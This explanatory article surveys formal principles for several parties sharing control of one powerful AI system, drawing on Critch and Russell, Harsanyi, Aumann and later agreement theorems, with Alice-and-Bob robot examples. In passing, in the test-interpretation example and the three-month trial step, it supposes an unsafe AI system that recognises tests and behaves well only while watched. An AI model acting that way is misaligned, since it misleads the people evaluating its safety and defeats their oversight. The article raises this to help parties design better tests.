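# Shared control of a powerful AI system by several parties: formal principles for negotiated control

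## The problem of several parties sharing one powerful AI

Shared control of an AI system means that several parties (people, companies or states) direct one system that acts for all of them. The parties usually want different things and often disagree about what will happen. Researchers who study negotiated control look for rules that a machine could follow and that every party would accept beforehand despite these differences. Andrew Critch, Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell published the core technical work in 2017 and 2018, building on much older economic research on group decisions. They call the parties "principals".

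*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) starts from two cases. In the first, two nations, either allies or adversaries, must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together. In the second, a couple buys a household robot and will eventually give it conflicting commands. In both cases, the parties must either agree on how much the system will serve each of them or get separate systems.

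The United States and China are still discussing separate AI systems, and joint ownership of a system is not among the reported topics. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would open a formal dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*, it covers safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants cooperation alongside strategic competition. In November, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

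*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes work with an assistive robot that has to mediate between a caregiver and a care recipient during a frailty assessment, and notes that most work on adapting robots to people assumes a single user. Assistants built on large language models also have this problem. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of such assistants, found that training a model to follow one user's instructions gives it little basis for resolving conflicts among several users. These assistants sometimes put a junior person's instruction ahead of a senior person's, or arbitrate inconsistently.

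### Why share at all

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch argued that sharing a very powerful technology is fairer than leaving it with one owner, and that people who can share something do not have to fight over it.

The second reason is that the parties will fall back on separate systems if talks fail. A shared system comes into existence only if every party prefers it to going alone, and talks may fail because the proposed plan serves someone badly or because the bargaining is so complicated that people give up. For the couple, Critch foresees "domestic disputes between domestic robots". For the nations, the result could be an arms race that leaves each less time to make sure its own system is safe. The question of whose values a joint system ought to serve therefore matters only if joint ownership is attractive enough for the parties to choose it. Improving the joint plan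 or shortening the bargaining should make that more likely.

*New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, adds a reason for developers to want to cooperate anyway. On this view, which group's values a superintelligence serves matters much less than whether it serves any human values at all. But developers disagree widely about how hard it is to make a superintelligence serve human values. A developer who thinks it is easy will see little risk in racing and will want more in return for agreeing not to race.

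The argument is strongest for a state that is nearly indifferent between sharing and racing, because a better joint plan can persuade it to share. If a state expects to win the race and keep everything, no improvement to the plan may be enough. Critch conceded to Filan that the historical precedent is also discouraging. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation commissioned game theorists, including Robert Aumann and Thomas Schelling, to devise protocols for nuclear disarmament, and they admitted that they had failed.

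Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, include shared control in a survey of 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. They call several parties delegating to one system "multi/single delegation", and they expect it to arise even where nobody planned for it. Outsiders will want a say over any system powerful enough to affect them. The builders may also disagree among themselves, since people who are unsure of success often don't discuss what they would do with it. The paper's "multiplicity thesis" combines this expectation with a second one, that people will copy the system and there will soon be many.

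Critch and Krueger hope that sharing would reduce idiosyncratic risk-taking as well as races. Suppose each of two groups would endanger the public for a cause that only it cares about. If both help govern the system, both have a reason to protect public safety, since they belong to the public, but only one supports each cause. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that sharing may not reduce risk. Coordination is harder in a larger governing body, and each member may leave a known danger for the others to address. Institutions that depend on one another can fail together or fall into groupthink. Companies that share a system may also use it to collude, which makes competition law relevant.

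For the multi/single case they propose five lines of research:

- keeping a committee's discussions private from the system it oversees;
- having the system model how the committee would deliberate;
- helping members to resolve factual disputes;
- finding plans that members can accept while disputes remain;
- giving each party direct control over some part of the system's execution.

They acknowledge that privacy and modelling conflict. They also see a drawback in plans that work without agreement on the facts, because people who no longer need to find out who is right may stop trying, and their beliefs may become less accurate.

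Critch and Krueger take seriously the objection that governments don't need this mathematics because diplomacy will be enough. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But they also cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which competing firms' trading algorithms interacted in a way that their owners had not foreseen. They don't predict whether diplomacy will be enough, but argue for preparing the technical options before anyone needs them.

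### Rules that a machine can carry out

A formal, AI-compatible principle is a function that takes each party's stated beliefs and preferences, along with everything the system has observed so far, and returns an action or a set of probabilities for choosing between actions. Critch calls the field "machine implementable social choice". A machine can execute such a function without asking anybody, and before signing, each party can run it through the futures that party considers likely and work out what it expects to get.

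A charter could instead have the owners vote on every case as it comes up. Nobody can compute the results in advance, because they depend on how the others vote and what they trade for their votes. A party that expects to be in the minority therefore has good reason to stay out. Voting is also too slow for a system that acts thousands of times a day. Its large advantage is that it can handle cases nobody foresaw, whereas a function has only the beliefs and wants that the parties managed to state. *MPAC* (2026), a coordination protocol for AI agents that answer to different owners, allows both approaches. When no one has authority over all the agents, the owners can agree among themselves, apply a policy they settled earlier, or go to an arbiter they have all accepted. A formal principle could serve as that policy.

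Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write down a simple function of this kind. The assistant picks the action *a* that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

where Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user *i* and wᵢ is that user's priority. Hard rules limit the choice; for instance, the assistant may not serve a junior request at the expense of a conflicting senior one. Somebody outside the formula fixes the priorities, and the users' differing beliefs about the world do not appear in it.

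They then tested whether 26 language models comply with explicit rules like these. Conflict between users made nearly all of them worse at carrying out the right instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the requests were compatible to 86.8% when they clashed, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4% to 82.0%, while GLM-5.3's fell only three points, from 94.2% to 91.2%. So giving a language model a rule in words doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, and checking the rule beforehand helps only to the extent that the model does.

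Instead of a weighted sum, the robot described by Civit and colleagues uses a graph in which each person's reasons are nodes, each with a base score between 0 and 1. Supporting reasons raise a score, opposing reasons lower it, and the robot recalculates as it makes new observations. The owners can read the graph to see why a preference won, but they still have to choose the base scores, so the problem of setting priorities remains.

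### The basic terms, with one robot

Alice and Bob, a hypothetical couple, share a robot that has one free hour a day. It can weed the garden, which Alice wants, or tidy the workshop, which Bob wants. Weeding in the rain achieves nothing.

A **utility** is a number that measures how much a party values an outcome. Suppose Alice assigns 10 to an hour of successful weeding, Bob assigns 10 to an hour of tidying, and each assigns 0 to anything else. The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. If Alice instead assigned 5 to a watered lawn, she would be indifferent between a watered lawn for certain and a coin toss between successful weeding and nothing.

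A **prior** is the set of probabilities a party holds when the parties make the agreement, before the system has observed anything. For now, let Alice and Bob both expect half of all days to be dry.

A **policy** is a rule for what the system does after every possible history of observations and actions. "Alternate between garden and workshop, whatever the weather" is a policy, and so is "weed on dry days and tidy on wet ones".

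A policy is **Pareto-optimal** when no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, with each party's outcome judged by its own beliefs. Under alternation the robot weeds every second day, and half of those days are wet, so Alice expects 2.5 a day and Bob expects 5. If the robot instead weeds on dry days and tidies the workshop on wet ones, each expects 5. Alternation was therefore not Pareto-optimal, because this change helps Alice without making Bob worse off. The weather policy is Pareto-optimal, but so is always tidying the workshop, which gives Bob 10 and Alice 0. Critch makes the same point about nations: a policy that serves one side and ignores the other can be Pareto-optimal, but no one would expect two nations to sign it.

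An **outside option** is what a party gets if there is no agreement, which negotiators call a BATNA ("best alternative to negotiated agreement"). Suppose Alice and Bob could each buy a cheaper robot, worth 3 a day after its cost. Alice will then refuse both a robot that always tidies the workshop and alternation, which gives her only 2.5. The couple will end up with two robots, although the weather policy would have given each of them 5. This is a small-scale version of the argument about racing. Critch told Filan that Pareto-optimality matters mainly because a plan with room for improvement may needlessly fall below somebody's outside option, and that party then rejects it.

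A fact is **common knowledge** when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Alice and Bob may each have read in the manual that the robot can't weed after dark, without either knowing that the other has read it. If they read the page aloud together, it becomes common knowledge. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) assume that the parties have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's priors, and call the assumption about priors critical. If Bob learned only later what Alice believed, he might revise his beliefs, and the agreement would then rest on beliefs he no longer held.

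### Disagreement about values and disagreement about facts

So far, Alice and Bob have disagreed only about what they want, and the standard theory works well for that case. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, if the parties share a prior, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. Alice and Bob can therefore settle their dispute over the garden and workshop by choosing the weights.

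Disagreements about facts often have a different remedy from disagreements about preferences. Critch and Krueger describe an organiser looking for a workshop venue. Some guests will come only to a certain secluded place, while others would enjoy it too but wrongly believe it is hard to reach. The organiser has to accommodate the first group's taste, but can tell the second group that the place is a 20-minute taxi ride from the airport. Critch told Filan that a designer should likewise leave people's preferences undisturbed, while beliefs can change when people share information.

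Some factual disagreements remain even after the parties share their information, and these break the standard theory. Critch and Russell illustrate this with a piece of trivia on which neither Alice nor Bob would otherwise base any decision, whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Suppose each is 80% sure of a different year, and they have $100 to divide. An even split gives each of them $50, but if an arbiter looks up the year and gives the whole sum to whoever was right, each expects $80. Both therefore prefer the bet, and the birth year decides who gets the money. If both had been 80% sure of 1958, the same bet would have been worth $80 to the person paid if the year was 1958 and $20 to the other, so the mutual gain comes entirely from the disagreement. The gain is also partly an illusion, because their expected payments add up to $160 and there is only $100 to divide.

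Fixed weights give no reason to prefer such a bet, because they stay the same whichever year proves correct. Critch and Russell show that Harsanyi's theorem fails when the parties have different priors. They replace it with a Pareto-optimal control theorem, under which the weights change with what the system observes.

### The order of an agreement

Critch lists six problems that this result leaves open, including outside options, trade in information and honest reporting, and ranks them by difficulty. Parties making an actual agreement would meet these problems in a different order. They would first exchange information to settle what factual disagreements they can, because any that remain become bets between them. Next they would choose a decision rule that allows for the remaining disagreements, and work out how it would shift influence among them as the system runs. They would then know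 how much they are staking on their own predictions and could decide whether to limit it. Bargaining over starting weights makes sense only after that, because a weight means little until the parties know the rule that will change it. They also need truthful statements of belief and preference, but a party that understands the rule can see what it would gain from a false one. Finally, they would set up the votes, vetoes and keys that hold everyone to the agreement, including any party that has lost influence under it and would now do better to leave.

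## Which differences of belief can be removed before an agreement

People who disagree about a fact have often just seen different evidence. They may also mean different things by the same word, or have started from different assumptions before seeing any evidence. Parties negotiating over a shared system need to know which cause applies, because each calls for a different remedy. If they could resolve all their differences of belief, Harsanyi's fixed weights would be enough.

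Mathematical results going back to the 1970s imply that ideal reasoners who started from the same assumptions could resolve all their differences of belief by talking. Critch thinks real people are so far from this ideal that the results describe them badly.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved the oldest of these results in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and the probability each now gives to an event is common knowledge between them, then the two probabilities are equal. This holds even if their evidence is completely different and neither knows what the other's evidence is.

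In this theorem, Aumann uses "prior" to mean what each person believed before collecting any private evidence. The priors in a shared-control agreement are whatever the parties believe when they sign, perhaps after years of collecting evidence, and Aumann would call those beliefs posteriors. The belief held before any private evidence is an *original prior*, and people with the same original prior have a *common prior*.

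The common knowledge condition requires more than each person knowing the other's probability estimate. Suppose a dealer has delivered Alice and Bob's robot in a sealed crate. It is one of four models, numbered 1 to 4, and both initially think each model equally likely. Only models 1 and 4 are waterproof. Alice has read enough of the label to tell whether the robot is one of the first two models or one of the last two. Bob knows that model 4 comes in a bigger crate, so he can tell whether the robot is model 4, but nothing more. Each knows what the other was able to check. The robot is model 1.

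Alice has narrowed the possibilities to models 1 and 2, so she gives "waterproof" a probability of 1/2. Bob has narrowed them to 1, 2 and 3, so he gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's number. Alice knows the robot isn't model 4, which puts Bob at 1/3. Bob knows that Alice is at 1/2, because each of the pairs she might be looking at contains one waterproof model. So they know each other's estimates and still disagree. But for all Bob knows the robot is model 3. In that case Alice would be hesitating between 3 and 4, and she wouldn't know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1. His estimate is therefore not common knowledge, and the theorem does not apply. (The four possibilities are Aumann's own example, with a robot added.)

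Now Bob says "one third" aloud. From this Alice learns that the robot isn't model 4, and both know that she has learned it. If it were model 3, Alice would now be sure of that, and her probability would drop to 0. She says "one half" instead, so Bob rules out model 3 and raises his probability to 1/2 as well.

The proof takes a few lines. Let P be the smallest set of possibilities that Alice and Bob commonly know to contain the truth. In the example P is all four models before they speak and just models 1 and 2 afterwards. Alice's evidence divides P into parts. If her estimate of an event A is common knowledge, it must be the same number q₁ in every part, and adding up the parts gives

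p(A and P) = q₁ · p(P).

Bob's evidence divides P differently, but the same addition gives p(A and P) = q₂ · p(P). Since p is the same prior in both equations, q₁ = q₂. If Alice and Bob had started with different priors, each equation would use a different p, and q₁ and q₂ could differ.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

Aumann's theorem assumes that people's estimates are already common knowledge, but doesn't show how they become so. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that two people can make their estimates common knowledge by taking turns announcing their current probability and updating on what they hear. If they have a common prior and each could have observed only a finite number of things, they will always reach the same probability after finitely many turns.

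Agreement can come without any visible progress toward it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 turns and agree on the next. Each repetition rules out some possibilities, as Alice's "one half" did, even though neither estimate changes.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved that almost any finite exchange of estimates could be the start of a rational conversation. In one example, an expert keeps saying 3/4 and a listener keeps answering 1/4, until the listener suddenly switches to 3/4. The only exceptions are exchanges in which one person claims complete certainty and the other doesn't agree at once. The estimates exchanged in a deadlocked meeting therefore aren't enough for a negotiator to conclude that the other side is irrational, or even that it started from a different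 prior.

A bare estimate also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose bias is unknown, where every bias is equally likely at the start. If Alice tosses it once and gets heads, she should put the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If Bob tosses it once and gets tails, he should say 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can deduce the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. But Alice would also have said 2/3 after three heads and a tail, and Bob would also have said 1/3 after one head and three tails. Suppose she has made four tosses and doesn't know how many he has made. If he made one, their combined evidence is three heads and two tails, and she should move to 4/7. If he made four, she should move to 1/2. More rounds of estimates would eventually bring them together, but Bob could make those rounds unnecessary by reporting his tosses.

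Parties can agree on an estimate without learning each other's evidence. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever*, published under the same title, gives an example with two fair dice. Alice and Bob each roll one in private, and both get a six. Each estimates a 1/6 probability that the rolls match. They agree, but neither has learned anything about the other's roll, because each would have given the same estimate whatever they rolled. If Alice instead told Bob that she rolled a six, he would know that the rolls match.

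Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such cases are rare, in the sense that exchanging estimates leads in one step, with probability 1, to the same answer as pooling all the evidence. If the dice are very slightly uneven, for example, each roll produces a slightly different estimate, so an exact estimate reveals the roll. The result is less reassuring for people, because they don't state probabilities to the third decimal place and couldn't infer the evidence from them if they did.

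People who agree from the start can also gain from comparing evidence. In another example from the LessWrong review, a coin is biased 90% towards either heads or tails, and somebody flips it twice. Two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and both see heads. Each is 90% confident that the bias is towards heads. When they learn that they agree, both should move up to about 94%, since they may have seen different flips. If they then tell each other which flip they saw, they will end at 90% if it was the same one and 99% if it was not. Two governments that are both 90% sure a system is safe are in the same position if neither knows whether the other relied on the same test report.

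### How long the conversation takes

A conversation that ends after finitely many turns could still last longer than anyone's life. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected to find that this was why honest people go on disagreeing, and found the opposite. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, has Alice and Bob take turns announcing their estimate of some quantity between 0 and 1. They will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

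1 / (δε²)

messages. To agree within 0.1 with 90% probability, they need at most 1,000 messages. To agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, they need at most 64, and Aaronson remarks that if any two people could get even that close on climate change after an hour's talk, the world would be a remarkably different place. The bound doesn't depend on how much the two of them know.

The number of messages is limited because evidence spreads estimates out. Before hearing a message, a person's estimate is an average of the estimates that the possible messages would produce. While Alice and Bob still disagree by more than ε with probability above δ, each message raises the average of the squared estimate by more than δε². That average can't exceed 1, because no estimate can, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) messages.

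Several parties can do this too. If N parties pass messages around a network in which any two are at most d links apart, they need on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages for every pair to agree. Five states that all talk to one another directly would need about five times as many messages as the formula gives for a pair, up to a constant factor. Each party can also just say "high", "medium" or "low" to show how its estimate compares with that of an onlooker who has heard the conversation so far. The upper bound on the number of messages is then much larger.

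The obstacle is the reasoning each person must do between messages. To interpret Bob's estimate, Alice has to consider everything he might have seen, what he would have said in each case, and how he would have interpreted her last message. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate this reasoning, but the number of steps is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for agreement within 1/4 with probability 3/4, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is 4⁹, or 262,144, and Aaronson acknowledges that the procedure isn't practical.

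His paper also contains a simple test of whether a real conversation fits the theory. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice is about to tell him that she thinks the chance is 90%. If they are ideal reasoners with a common prior, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, though he might land on 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. Hardly anyone enters an argument expecting such a large change, and a more usual guess would be that Bob moves to 10% or 15%. A negotiator who expects the other side to move only a little must think that at least one condition of the theory fails, and it is worth asking which one.

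### When agreement leads to poor decisions

Alice and Bob can agree quickly and still be wrong, because Aaronson's bound concerns only how far apart their estimates are. For example, two people who ignored all their evidence and both gave 1/2 as their estimate would agree without communicating.

Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, showed how much reward people can lose by ending a conversation as soon as they agree on the best action. In their model, Alice and Bob each observe something and talk, and then a third person, Charlie, acts on what they have said. Charlie is in much the same position as a shared AI system. All three receive the same reward, which is at most 1. Bedaywi and colleagues constructed cases in which Alice and Bob agree immediately on the best action, although a longer conversation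 would have let Charlie choose perfectly. If the shortest such conversation takes ten bits, the reward from immediate agreement can be as low as 1/32.

Waiting for lasting agreement does not solve the problem. Bedaywi and colleagues define lasting agreement as the point after which further exchange would never change the preferred action. In some cases, the number of rounds needed to reach that point grows in proportion to the number of things each person might have observed. Alice and Bob would then finish exponentially sooner by telling each other what they saw.

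Their alternative is to design the conversation around the decision. Whenever a short and useful conversation exists, their algorithm finds one that is nearly as useful in a reasonable computing time. The length of the conversation it finds doesn't depend on how much each person might have seen, but it may be exponentially longer than the best possible conversation. They prove that when the decisions have to be perfect, no efficient method can avoid this in general unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve).

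For parties negotiating over a shared system, the result supports exchanging whatever evidence would change the system's actions instead of trying to agree about everything. It doesn't transfer directly, because the people in the model want the same outcome and so have no reason to mislead Charlie. They also know the joint probabilities of everything they might observe, which amounts to a common prior. Bedaywi and colleagues mention newer agreement protocols that don't need priors and are easier to compute, but researchers have shown that these lead to good decisions only under further conditions on the problem.

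### Whether people have a common prior

The results so far all assume a common prior, with the partial exception of the newer protocols. Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, and thought his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions plainly keep disagreeing. But he didn't think this was conclusive, because each might suspect the other of a systematic bias in weighing the evidence.

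The economist Robin Hanson has the most ambitious argument for common priors. In the usual models everyone knows everyone's original prior, so nobody can ask where those priors came from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which people don't yet know which prior they will receive. What a person believes at that stage is a "pre-prior". Hanson's condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is that people's priors should be what they would get by taking their pre-priors and learning who had received which prior:

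qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

Here qᵢ is the pre-prior of person i, the p's are the priors that everyone received, and E is any event.

Suppose a coin toss decided which of Alice and Bob would be born an optimist and which a pessimist. The optimist starts out 80% sure that household robots last ten years, and the pessimist only 20% sure. The coin has no influence on robots, so before the toss Alice would have to give them the same chance of lasting whichever way it fell. Yet she believes 80% as the optimist and would have believed 20% as the pessimist. At most one of these can equal her figure from before the toss, so she violates the condition. To keep her 80%, she would have to believe that she was more likely to be born an optimist in a world where robots last.

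Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data, but one favours a finite universe and the other an infinite one. If they attribute the disagreement to their priors, each must believe that his own prior would have been different had the universe been different, and that the other's would not. Ordinary genetics gives neither of them any basis for believing this. Siblings inherit their parents' genes by the same random process, and they are no more likely to inherit a gene for optimism when optimism is justified. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

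This is a useful question to ask a party in the negotiation. A company that is unusually confident in its own safety methods could ask whether it would have been just as confident if the methods were bad, for instance because people who doubted them never applied for a job there. If so, it should trust its confidence less. But as Hanson's title states, the parties can still hold different priors if they also disagree about where those priors came from. A government can sincerely believe that its institutions are better at finding the truth than its rival's. The condition also doesn't determine which common prior two parties who accept it should adopt. There is little published criticism of the argument. About twelve years after the paper appeared, Hanson reported in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that it had only 17 citations.

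Aaronson's work on short conversations led him to reject the common prior. Neither the number of messages nor the amount of evidence explained lasting disagreement, so he looked for the explanation in the priors themselves. He argues that Sunday school lessons form part of a five-year-old's prior, rather than updating an earlier prior over all possible religions. A prior shared by every rational being would also have to be shared by a five-legged extraterrestrial, so human genes couldn't determine it. Aaronson suggests that people's priors are part of what makes them who they are. Shakespeare's Caesar, for example, believes he will be safe on the Ides of March, and a Caesar who thought otherwise would be a different person. Even if this is right about Caesar, a government that defended its estimate of accident risk in the same way would persuade few of its partners.

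Economists have argued for decades over the assumption of common priors. Morris (1995) asks why they let each person have a personal utility function but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each decision maker. According to Hanson, Aumann later argued that common priors follow from common knowledge of rationality, but neither Morris nor Faruk Gul found the argument compelling. One reason for keeping the assumption has been the fear that a theory without it could explain any behaviour. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* studies models that drop the assumption, and argues that this fear is unfounded and that such models still give useful results.

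In his interview with Filan, Critch sides with the doubters. He argues that a person's prior, on any reasonable reading, comes from a time before they had met many other people, and that people differ in their genes, culture and education. He thinks people fall well short of what the theorem requires, perhaps reaching 0.3 on a scale where it requires a 1.

Filan replied that people can revise their priors. For example, he could learn a basic rule of logic and then form different beliefs from the same evidence, or change his mind about how strongly to favour simple explanations. If so, two people from different cultures may be able to reach a common prior by argument even where exchanging observations would not help. Critch agreed that people do this but denied that it was Bayesian updating, since someone who revises a prior this way has become a different Bayesian reasoner.

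That exchange leads to Critch's broader complaint that no physical being can be the ideal Bayesian the theory describes, because the computation would be infinite. People change their beliefs just by thinking, without observing anything new. His example is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing who in it they will be. People who try it learn no new facts, but it can change their views about what is fair.

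This objection weakens the proof that rational people must agree, but it also gives the parties another way to reduce disagreement, which is to think further. Hanson's argument is an example, since someone who accepts it may abandon a confident belief without any new evidence. But nobody can say in advance when the thinking will be finished. Critch admits that his framework doesn't handle this well either, because it treats the parties as Bayesians whose priors stay fixed after they sign, even though some of them will keep thinking.

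### Whether people know what they disagree about

Critch also objects to the condition of common knowledge. Filan says that he often has disputes in which both people know they disagree, but Critch doubts that they know what they disagree about. He imagines two people arguing over whether people should have privacy from AI systems. They eventually narrow the dispute to whether people without this privacy will end up distressed. This is progress, but they stop there without settling what "distressed" means. One of them may count a racing mind and slightly sweaty palms, while the other has something much worse in mind.

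In Critch's experience, people who seem stuck in a disagreement can always find some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information if they talk for longer, and until then both were wrong about the nature of their disagreement. He offers no data to support this. If his experience is typical, though, many apparent differences in priors are really differences in vocabulary or evidence, which the parties can remove by talking.

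Critch's theorem requires the parties to have common knowledge of their differing priors at signing. Aumann's theorem permits this if their original priors also differed. But if people rarely have common knowledge of their disagreements, as Critch told Filan, the parties will rarely meet this condition.

How much damage this does depends on what the assumption is for. The calculation of a Pareto-optimal policy works with any beliefs the parties enter, and the assumption only ensures that they have finished adjusting their beliefs in response to one another. If two parties sign while they still mean different things by "distress", the system will settle bets that neither of them intended to make.

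In a footnote, Critch and Russell accept a weaker condition, that the parties have reached a persistent disagreement that the system can't mediate. They leave helping parties reach common knowledge, or removing the need for it, to future work. Philosophers and economists have already developed weaker versions of common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* mentions approximate common knowledge and common belief, which are more plausible where the strict form seems impossible. For a negotiation, a reasonable substitute would be that each party can state the others' positions and the definitions behind them in words the others accept.

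### The same evidence read differently

Parties who have agreed on definitions may still have different priors, and they might hope that evidence will remove the remaining disagreement. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, examines whether it will, using a model where two people with different priors watch the same endless series of signals. Earlier economists had shown that, under mild conditions, the two people's beliefs will merge if both are certain how to interpret the signals.

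*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016) proves that a vanishingly small uncertainty about how signals relate to the truth can leave people with substantially different beliefs, even after infinitely many signals.

Two parties can keep disagreeing however much evidence they share if they interpret it differently. Suppose two governments both start at 50% on whether a system is safe, then watch it pass 90% of an endless series of tests. One thinks a safe system is nine times as likely as an unsafe one to produce this pass rate, so it ends up 90% sure that the system is safe. The other thinks an unsafe system would recognise the tests and pass just as often, so it stays at 50%. Further tests only make them surer of the pass rate, which they already agree on. These governments interpret the tests very differently from the start, but Acemoglu and colleagues showed that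 a far smaller doubt about how to interpret evidence can be enough to cause lasting disagreement. They also found conditions under which a small doubt leaves only a small gap, so lasting disagreement isn't inevitable.

So the parties to a shared system can't just sign an agreement and expect the system's observations to resolve their differences of belief. They have to discuss what each observation would mean to them, preferably beforehand, when none of them knows whose view the result will favour.

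### What to do before signing

The theory and Critch's objections to it lead to much the same practical advice. Suppose two companies want to share a system, but the first puts the chance that it is prone to serious accidents at 1% and the second puts it at 20%.

1. **Share the evidence.** The companies exchange test results, incident logs and the reasoning that connects them to their estimates. They also say where each item came from, so that they don't count one report twice. Critch told Filan that he would like to see researchers design mechanisms for this, so that all the institutions governing a powerful system have the same information. He suggested that an institution that starts out knowing more might sell what it knows to the others. Where a company can't reveal a secret, it can still state an estimate and let the other draw inferences from it, although this works only if the other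 believes it. Aumann's theorem has the same limitation: announcing estimates makes them common knowledge only between people who trust each other, and a party that expects to gain influence from its stated beliefs has a reason to misstate them.

2. **Define the terms.** The first company turns out to have been counting only accidents that kill someone. Once both count any accident that causes an injury or shuts down a public service, its estimate rises from 1% to 5%. Fifteen of the nineteen percentage points between them remain, and these are about the system itself.

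3. **Name the observations that would divide or reconcile them.** The companies consider a three-month trial. Both think that a safe system would get through it without incident 90% of the time, and an accident-prone one 30% of the time. If the trial goes well, the first company should move from 5% to about 2% and the second from 20% to about 8%, which cuts the gap from 15 points to 6. But suppose the second company believes that an accident-prone system would behave well while people were watching, and would also pass 90% of the time. A successful trial then leaves it at 20% while the first company still drops to 2%, and the gap grows to 18 points. The companies should find this out before they pay for the trial. If they do read it differently, they need another test, perhaps one that the system can't distinguish from ordinary use.

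4. **Record what is left.** They can stop when each has heard the other's case and neither wants to revise, which is the state that Critch and Russell's theorem assumes. Repeated positions alone are not a sign that they have reached it, since Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that an exchange can look frozen just before it ends in agreement. The record should list the observations that the system is likely to make and the probability that each company gives to them. With the original readings of the trial, for example, the first company expects the system to get through without incident with probability 87%, and the second with probability 78%. If they sign before running the trial, a decision rule that allows for their disagreement will need exactly these numbers, because it will shift influence towards the company that predicted the result better.

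## A decision rule for parties who still disagree about the facts

Parties will usually still disagree about some facts after discussing them as far as they can. They then need a rule for choosing the system's actions that doesn't require settling who is right. Harsanyi's weighted sum is the natural place to start, although it works only for parties who agree on the facts.

### Harsanyi's theorem

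Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a group should rank uncertain prospects when each member ranks them by expected utility. He assumed that the group also ranks them by expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Mongin (1994) gives the conclusion in one line. The group's utility must have the form

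u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where each member has a fixed weight a and the constant b makes no difference to any choice. Economists still build on this result. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), for example, treats Harsanyi's article as the seminal work on combining preferences under risk.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof by dividing fruit between two people. It works equally well with Alice and Bob's robot. Suppose a coin toss decides what the robot does today, and compare two plans. Under the joint plan, the robot does both the garden and the workshop if the coin lands heads, and neither if it lands tails. Under the separate plan, it does only the garden on heads and only the workshop on tails. Both plans give Alice an even chance of a weeded garden and Bob an even chance of a tidy workshop.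 Each of them is indifferent between the plans, so the group must be too. If V is the group's utility, and doing neither job counts as 0, then

½V(both) = ½V(garden only) + ½V(workshop only).

The value of doing both jobs is therefore the sum of their separate values. When a prospect affects only Alice, the group must rank it as she does, so V(garden only) is her utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight.

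The argument depends on Alice and Bob agreeing about the coin. Suppose Alice thinks it will land heads with probability 90%, and Bob thinks 10%. Alice is still indifferent, because she gets her garden on heads under both plans. But Bob now thinks he has a 10% chance of a tidy workshop under the joint plan and a 90% chance under the separate one. The group can therefore no longer be indifferent, and we can no longer simply add Alice's and Bob's values to get the group's.

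Economists call a situation "risk" if everyone uses the same probabilities, as at a roulette table, and "uncertainty" if people have to supply their own, as at a horse race. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that Harsanyi's theorem applies to risk and does not extend well to uncertainty. They also describe a long dispute over whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, as Harsanyi believed, but parties who only want a workable agreement don't need to resolve it.

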